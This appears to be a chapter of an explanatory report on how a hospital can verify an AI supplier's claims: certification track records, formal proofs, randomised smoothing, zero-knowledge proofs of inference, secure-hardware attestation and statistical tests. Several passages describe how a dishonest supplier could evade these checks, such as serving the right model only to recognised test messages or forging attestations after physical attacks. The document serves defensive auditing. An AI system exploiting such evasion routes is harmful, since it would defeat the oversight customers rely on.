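In the 2000s many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, a company that certified privacy policies. The economist Benjamin Edelman compared certified and uncertified sites among roughly half a million popular ones, using data from SiteAdvisor, a service that automatically checked whether sites sent spam or offered harmful downloads. SiteAdvisor rated 5.4% of the certified sites as untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others, so visitors had reason to trust a site less if it displayed the seal.

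Edelman's explanation was adverse selection. A seal does little for a well-known shop, which customers already trust, but a lot for a dubious site. If the certifier barely checks, dubious sites are the most eager to apply. Sites with a seal from the Better Business Bureau, which vetted applicants more strictly, were slightly better than average.

SiteAdvisor and TRUSTe measured slightly different things, since a site can send a lot of spam without breaking its own privacy policy. But ordinary visitors could hardly have known how little the seal meant. The Federal Trade Commission, an American consumer protection agency, later charged that TRUSTe had failed to make its promised yearly checks more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013, and TRUSTe settled.

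#### ISO 14001 and pollution

Among long-established standards, ISO 14001 is the most similar to ISO/IEC 42001. It sets requirements for how an organisation manages its effect on the environment, but it doesn't limit pollution. Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash (2005) studied more than 3,000 American facilities subject to the Clean Air Act. After adjusting for the kinds of facility that choose to seek certification, they estimated that certified facilities spent about 25 fewer days a year in breach of the rules.

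Allen Blackman (2012) found no such benefit in Mexico. He compared certified plants with similar uncertified ones, using data on more than 80,000 facilities. Plants that regulators had recently fined were more likely to seek a certificate, much as dubious websites had sought seals. Certification had no large and lasting effect on how often regulators fined the plants.

Neither study was an experiment, and they measured compliance differently, so some of the contrast may come from their methods. Fines also depend on where inspectors go. The rest may be because a management system helps a company that already wants to obey the rules or fears what will happen if it doesn't. A buyer can't infer much about any one factory from an average effect as small as 25 days.

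#### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants that carried the CE mark. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had approved its quality system and the design of the implants. But PIP filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone that was not approved for medical use. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010. By then, as many as 400,000 women around the world had received PIP implants.

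Between 1998 and 2008, TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times, always with notice. It never examined the company's business records or had the implants inspected, according to a 2017 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. The court held that the law then in force did not generally require notified bodies to do either, or to visit unannounced, unless they had evidence that something was wrong. A German patient in the case had argued that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have revealed that it was using the wrong silicone.

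PIP knew in advance when TÜV Rheinland would visit, so it had to deceive the certifier only on those days. A determined fraudster can fool a good auditor, and TÜV Rheinland was also a victim of the deception, but a French appeal court found it negligent in 2021. EU law now requires notified bodies to make unannounced visits to makers of medical devices at least once every five years. This is a clear improvement, but a dishonest company can still go years between unannounced visits.

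### What separates the better schemes

These schemes differ in too many ways for anyone to prove which feature matters most, but TRUSTe and TÜV Rheinland, which both failed, relied heavily on what their customers chose to show them. In Gujarat, where audits did reduce pollution, someone returned unannounced to measure the emissions again. A certifier is much harder to fool if it examines the product itself at times the supplier cannot predict.

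Consequences matter too. The Better Business Bureau's stricter vetting kept some bad sites out, while a certifier that skipped its yearly checks could not remove a site that had got worse. American factories and those in Gujarat also faced a regulator that could punish them. The AI schemes have these features to different degrees:

| Feature | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 | EU notified body for medical devices |
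|---|---|---|---|
| Examines the product itself | No, only how the company manages it | Yes, at least every three months | Yes, partly through the manufacturer's own records |
| Makes unannounced visits | Only in special cases, such as after a complaint | The quarterly tests follow a timetable | At least once every five years |
| Someone independent approves the assessor | Yes, an accreditation body | No, AIUC does | Yes, a national authority |
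| The assessor loses money if the product does harm | Only through lawsuits or a damaged reputation | Perhaps, depending on who carries the insurance | Only through lawsuits or a damaged reputation |

None of the three is best in every respect. A supplier with both an accredited management certificate and a separate product test would offer better evidence than a supplier with only one, because the certificate and the test would miss different problems.

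Frontier AI has even less than this. The White House accord calls for outside auditors or evaluators but doesn't define who is qualified or what independence requires, an objection Desai (2026) raises in *Schellman CEO*. Desai runs an audit firm that sells AI assessments, but the objection is valid. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body to accredit AI auditors and assign them to companies. Accreditation would be of little use until auditors have agreed criteria, but accrediting them might force people to write some.

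### Three questions about a certificate

Suppose the hospital's supplier presents an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, issued in March 2026. The hospital would learn that an outside auditor had found working procedures for managing AI, and that the supplier had been willing to pay for the audit and open its records. It would not learn how often the model writes a dangerous draft, whether nurses notice, or whether the tool suits patients who write in broken English. The hospital should ask the supplier three questions:

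1. What exactly does the certificate cover? The supplier should name the offices, teams and products, and supply its statement of applicability. If the certificate covers only the team that makes its billing software, it is irrelevant. For a product certificate, the hospital should also compare the version and settings with those it will use.
2. What would have made you fail? The supplier should describe the tests or records the auditor examined, any faults the auditor found and how it repaired them. The certifier can say how many applicants it has turned away and how many certificates it has withdrawn. If it has never done either, the certificate is like the easy test that most careless developers pass.
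3. Who checks the certifier, and what does it lose if it is wrong? The hospital should confirm the accreditation and the certificate's current status with the organisations that issued them, not from a copy that the supplier provides.

Good answers would let the hospital shorten parts of its own audit. Its AAL-2 auditor could read the certifier's findings on staff training and complaint handling, recheck a few, and spend the time saved on the drafting tool. The dosing tests should not change, since no certifier has done them. Poor answers should lower the hospital's trust in the supplier, because a company that advertises a certificate for the wrong product is either careless or hoping customers won't notice.

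## Proving properties with mathematics, cryptography and hardware

An audit or certificate describes the supplier's model as it was when examined. If the supplier switched to a cheaper model a week later, the nurses might not notice, and the auditor might not find out until the next visit. Mathematics, cryptography and secure hardware can settle some questions of this kind without anyone having to take the supplier's word. Each method establishes a narrow fact under particular assumptions, so a buyer needs to know exactly what that fact is.

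### Machine-checked proofs about software

Formal verification mathematically proves that a program has a stated property for every possible input. Testing the program, even on a million inputs, gives no certainty about inputs that were not tested.

Suppose the supplier adds a dose filter, an ordinary program that blocks some drafts before a nurse sees them. Someone first writes a specification, which states in a formal language the property to be proved, perhaps that the filter never releases a draft in which a drug's name precedes a number of milligrams above the hospital's limit for that drug. A person or an AI model then writes the proof in small steps, and a program called a proof checker confirms that each step follows the rules of logic. Lean and Rocq are widely used for this.

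Nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model writes a nonsensical proof, because the checker will reject it and the model can try again. The checker is small enough for people to examine closely.

The main obstacle used to be the amount of work required. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the work on seL4, the core of an operating system, at about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. Anthropic and the company Theorem reported much faster progress in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026). They took 239 tests, from 123 software libraries, from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for crashes in open-source software by feeding it huge numbers of odd inputs. They turned each test into a statement to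 prove: that the program would finish normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

Claude wrote the proofs and Rocq checked them, which took a few weeks. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that the proofs have 900 times as many lines as the seL4 proof. Line counts are a poor measure of difficulty, but no team of people could have written that much in a few weeks. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, and patched some of the programs.

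The proofs have limits, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) sets out. They cover only programs compiled for RISC-V, a type of processor, that run one task at a time with a fixed amount of memory, and they rely on a mathematical model of how Linux behaves. A library could still have bugs in parts the tests never reach, or give a wrong answer without crashing, which in a hospital might be worse than a crash.

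Tolmach and Klaus (2026) write for a company that sells formal verification, but in *The proof is in the spec* they warn that a checked proof covers only its own specification and model of the software. As proofs get easier to produce, they argue, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove. For example, the dose filter could release a draft that tells a patient to take "five tablets" without violating the specification, because the draft mentions no milligrams. If someone typed a limit of 25 mg instead of 2.5 mg, a correct proof would guarantee that the filter enforced the wrong limit. The hospital's pharmacists should therefore read the specification and the table of limits, and let the proof checker verify the proof.

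### Why neural networks are harder

The model that writes the drafts is a neural network, which consists of learned numbers rather than instructions a programmer wrote. In one common design, each unit passes on its input if the input is positive and otherwise outputs zero. A network with 300 such units can have up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) combinations of active and inactive units, far more than anyone could check one by one.

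Verification programs avoid listing the combinations by calculating the highest and lowest values that each layer of the network could produce. They split the problem into smaller cases only where these bounds are too loose to determine whether the property holds. This works well for small networks, but the bounds tend to get looser with every layer.

Researchers compare their programs for verifying neural networks in a yearly competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) still describes neural network verification as an open problem. A typical task is to determine whether any change below a certain size to the pixels of a given image could make the network classify it differently. A program earns 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one, which is sensible because people might rely on a false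 proof of safety.

VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters (learned numbers), is one of the larger networks in the competition. Verifiers have proved some of its properties for small changes to particular images. Llama 4 Maverick, a language model from Meta, has 400 billion parameters, nearly 3,000 times as many.

Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but real computers round their results, so a proof may fail for a borderline input on the machine that runs the network. The competition's organisers tightened their rules on rounding in 2026, but Ladner and colleagues concede that they could not remove the problem entirely. Even a perfect verifier would need a precise definition of a harmful reply to rule such replies out.

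### Certified robustness

A more modest aim is to prove that small changes to an input cannot change a model's answer. Suppose the hospital used another model to sort patients' photographs of moles into "urgent" and "routine". A slightly different camera, or someone tampering with a few pixels, should not turn an urgent case into a routine one.

In 2019, Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved a guarantee of this kind for a method called randomised smoothing. The model classifies many copies of the photograph, each with different random noise, and the most common answer wins. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the winning answer has a probability of at least p on each noisy copy, and p is more than one half, no change smaller than R can produce a different winner:

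R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For p = 0.99 it is about 2.33, so with σ = 0.5 the radius R is about 1.16. The formula works because a small change to the photograph moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly. The old and new clouds largely overlap, which limits how far the winner's share can fall. At distance R, it could fall to 50% in the worst case.

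The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in every pixel value. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If each runs from 0 to 1, a change of size 1.16 spread evenly would alter each value by 0.003, less than one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. Certified changes that affect the whole picture are therefore tiny.

The method treats the model as a black box, so it works for much larger networks than exact verification does. But the hospital doesn't know p, and must run the model many times to estimate it. If about 690 noisy copies all gave the same answer, the hospital could be 99.9% confident that p was at least 0.99. Using 100,000 copies would raise the radius only to about 1.9, even if they all agreed. More noise also increases the radius, but makes the photographs harder to classify. The guarantee covers only stability,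 so a model that wrongly calls a dangerous mole "routine" may keep giving that answer when the photograph changes slightly.

For text, distance is a poor guide to harm. "Take 5 mg" and "take 50 mg" differ by a single character, while two safe replies may have hardly a word in common. Versions of the method for text can guarantee that changing a few words will not change a filter's decision, but this is little help against an attacker who rewrites the whole request to get a dangerous answer.

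### Proving which model replied

Cryptographers can prove which model wrote a reply, which is more useful to the hospital. A supplier that charges for a large model could save money by sending some messages to a smaller one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) calls this model substitution, and includes less obvious cases such as using an altered version of the model the customer expects. According to Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), an attacker could also tamper with replies on their way to the user, and judging a model's identity from its output alone is unreliable.

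#### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement without revealing the secrets behind it. For an AI reply, it works in three steps:

1. The supplier publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that in practice fits only one exact set of weights.
2. For a given prompt and reply, the supplier computes a proof that a model with this fingerprint produced the reply.
3. The hospital runs a checking program on the proof, and learns nothing about the weights except that they match the fingerprint.

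The check can be short even when the calculation is enormous. Roughly speaking, the supplier encodes the calculation as polynomials (expressions such as x³ + 2x) so that any error produces a different polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree one million can agree at no more than a million values of x. If the checker compares them at a value chosen at random from 2⁶⁴ possibilities, it will miss the error less than once in ten trillion tries. The supplier has to commit to its calculation before it learns which value the checker will use. In many systems, hash functions, which scramble data into short fingerprints, supply both the commitment and the random value.

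Proving used to be much slower. *DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate that zkLLM, a system from 2024, would need about 18 days to prove a reply of 2,000 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) from a model with 13 billion parameters. Anthropic's FlashProve, released in November 2026 with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare, averages about nine seconds per request of 1,024 tokens to Llama 4 Maverick when it proves 24 requests together on one high-end graphics processor (GPU). The comparison is rough because the hardware differs and Maverick uses only about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for any one token.

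Generating the proofs still takes a lot of computation. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that proving takes about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model, and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested. Each proof is 18.78 MB and takes about 17 seconds to check on an ordinary processor. FlashProve also limits each request to 1,024 tokens (Razzaq, 2026, *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*). That is roughly 750 words, which might be too few for a patient's message, the relevant records, the hospital's instructions and the draft.

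The team proved in Lean that the protocol is sound, meaning a cheating supplier has almost no chance of getting a false proof past the checker. But the protocol exists as a paper, a Lean version and working code, and Pogorelec notes that Anthropic does not promise all three match. People still have to read the Lean statements to confirm they are the right ones, much as the pharmacists have to read the specification for the dose filter.

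Proofs that need less computation give up some guarantees. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to the whole calculation in 5.8 milliseconds and then opens only a randomly chosen path through the network for checking, which takes about 12 milliseconds. The proof includes some of the model's weights, so it would not suit a provider that wants to keep them all secret. A single check could also miss a small error elsewhere in the network.

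Similar proofs can cover training. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) takes 130.6 seconds to prove the training computation on 512 tokens for a 13-billion-parameter model. At that speed, covering a trillion tokens one batch after another would take about 8,000 years, so spot checks are the realistic use. A spot check could support a claim that the developer used a certain dataset, but it could hardly establish that the developer never trained on a pirated book.

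#### Secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area called a trusted execution environment. The processor encrypts the area's memory, so even the machine's owner should be unable to read or change it. When the program starts, the processor computes a fingerprint of the code, and optionally of the model's weights. It signs the fingerprint with a secret key tied to the chip, producing an attestation. The hospital checks the signature against the manufacturer's records, then compares the fingerprint with that of the version its pharmacists tested.

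Attestation can cover the filters and the hospital's instructions as well as the weights, as long as the supplier loads them all inside the protected area. It also requires much less computation than a zero-knowledge proof. In 2024, Jianwei Zhu and colleagues measured a slowdown of under 7% for typical language-model requests on Nvidia's H100 GPU. But the hospital has to trust the manufacturer's design, its key management and the physical security of the machine.

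#### Statistical tests

The method that takes the fewest resources is to compare the service's replies with replies known to come from the right model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test in which an auditor with a copy of the right model checks where the service's replies rank among the copy's own. Suppose the copy answers a message 99 times, and the auditor scores those replies and the service's reply on the same scale, then ranks all 100. If both come from the same model, the service's reply is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks. If the service's replies to many messages cluster near one end, the service is running something different from the copy.

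An honest supplier can look like it is cheating. *API-TAIL* (2026) notes that suppliers choose settings such as how much randomness to allow, often without documenting them, and these settings change the text even when the model is the same. A supplier that cheats only occasionally is also hard to detect, and still saves money.

If a supplier substitutes a cheaper model for only a small share of drafts, the hospital will struggle to detect it from the text. As a rough calculation, suppose the right model opens 30% of its drafts with "Thank you for your message" and the cheaper model opens 90% that way. The hospital compares 4,000 drafts from January with 4,000 from July, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the supplier uses the cheaper model for one in 20 of the July drafts, the share with that opening rises to 33%, and the hospital has about an 82% chance of noticing. If it does so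 for one in 100, the chance falls to about 9%. Comparing more features of the text would help, but a legitimate change of settings could also shift those features.

A dishonest supplier might also recognise the test messages and send only those to the right model. The auditor's messages must therefore look like ordinary ones, just as the hospital's own tests should come from accounts that look like any nurse's.

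### Checking a secret model

These methods could ease a long-standing conflict between assessors and developers. A developer may refuse to hand over its model's weights, while an assessor may refuse to hand over test questions that the developer could train on. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a system in which both sides load this material into the same protected area. The hardware runs the test on the model and signs the result, which goes into a public registry with the model's fingerprint. Users can then check that the service they are using has the same fingerprint. The system has a working prototype that uses the Llama-3.1 model.

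A zero-knowledge proof hides the model's weights from the assessor, but the developer still sees the assessor's questions because it has to run the model on them. The method is better suited to an assessor who doesn't mind revealing questions after the test but wants to rule out the developer secretly switching to another model. Razzaq also lists possible uses for regulators, such as enforcing a rule that companies serve only approved models. Tools like these would be essential at the highest audit levels.

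All of these methods prove facts about computation. A supplier can attach a valid proof that the tested model wrote a reply even if the reply tells a patient to take ten times the right dose. An attested score of 64.7 on a health test would establish that a particular model earned that score on particular questions. Pharmacists would still have to decide whether those were the right questions, and the hospital's board would have to decide whether the score was good enough. These methods can do even less to settle questions of fairness, consent or the purpose of a system.

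### Attacks on the hardware and the cryptography

Physical attacks are the main weakness of secure hardware. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and elsewhere published TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to observe the traffic between a processor and its memory. They recovered keys that sign Intel's attestations and could use them to forge attestations, which also undermined Nvidia's protection for AI chips. The attack requires physical access to the machine, and chip makers generally exclude such attacks from what they promise to prevent.

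That exclusion matters a great deal here because the supplier, which the hospital wants to check, might own the machine. Putting the machine in a data centre run by another company would help, since the supplier would then need an accomplice or have to break in. The hospital should also ask who can enter the room and whether anyone records their visits.

Every attestation also depends on a digital signature, and recent discoveries have made some older cryptography less certain. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which the American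 standards institute NIST published to protect against quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027 instead of several years from now.

Outsiders cannot tell whether the weaknesses affect the signatures that today's secure chips use. Many of these chips use elliptic-curve signatures, an older type that the new standards are meant to replace. A supplier that could forge such a signature could run any model on any machine and still produce an attestation that looks genuine. Replacing the signing method may be harder than updating a website, because some keys are built into the chip.

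FlashProve may be less exposed because it relies on hash functions, which Anthropic considers secure against quantum computers, according to Razzaq. One of NIST's post-quantum signature standards also relies on hash functions, so the companies' assurance about those standards is mildly encouraging, though it doesn't automatically extend to every hash function or proof system. A prototype that few outsiders have attacked may also have ordinary programming errors, which attackers could exploit without any new mathematics.

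### Identifying the hospital's model

The pharmacists' results from January apply to version 3.1 of the model, with the hospital's instructions of 11 January 2027 and all safeguards on. The safety case that begins on 1 July depends on patients getting replies from that same combination. The hospital could check this in several ways:

| Method | What the hospital would learn | Extra cost | How the supplier could still cheat |
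|---|---|---|---|
| Secure hardware in another company's data centre | That a reply came from a machine with the tested weights, instructions and filters | A few percent more computing time, plus setup | By attacking the machine physically or forging the signature |
| Zero-knowledge proofs for 100 random replies a day | That the tested weights produced those replies | About 16 minutes a day on one GPU, at FlashProve's speed | By changing a filter outside the proof |
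| A statistical comparison with January's drafts | Whether replies as a whole still resemble the tested model's | Mostly staff time | By substituting only a few replies |

If the supplier used a cheaper model for 1% of replies, checking proofs for 100 random replies would miss all of them about 37% of the time. Repeating the check daily for a week would reduce that chance to below 0.1%. The hospital should choose which replies to check after it has received them, and count a missing proof as a failure. For now, it could use FlashProve for this only if the supplier's model was Llama 4 Maverick, which Anthropic used to test the system, and the messages were short enough.

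Secure hardware is therefore the best choice for the hospital in 2027, with a statistical comparison as a cheap backup. The procedure could be:

1. In January, the supplier computes fingerprints for the weights, the instructions and the filters while the pharmacists run their test. The hospital keeps a dated copy of the fingerprints.
2. The hospital's outside auditor confirms that the fingerprints belong to the tested version, and that the attestation covers every program that can change a draft.
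3. From 1 July, the hospital's software checks a fresh attestation every hour and accepts drafts only over a secure connection to the attested machine.
4. Once a month, the auditor compares a sample of recent drafts with fresh ones from the tested model.
5. If a fingerprint doesn't match, the software stops the drafts and staff write the replies themselves.

The fifth step will sometimes stop the service after a harmless change, because even correcting a spelling mistake in the instructions changes the fingerprint. The supplier should therefore send the new fingerprint at least a week before each change, so the auditor can confirm what has changed and the hospital can decide whether to repeat the dosing tests. The contract should also require the supplier to name the signature method its chips use and give a date for moving to a post-quantum one. If the supplier cannot give a date because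 it is waiting for new chips, the hospital should rely more on the auditor's monthly comparison until they arrive.
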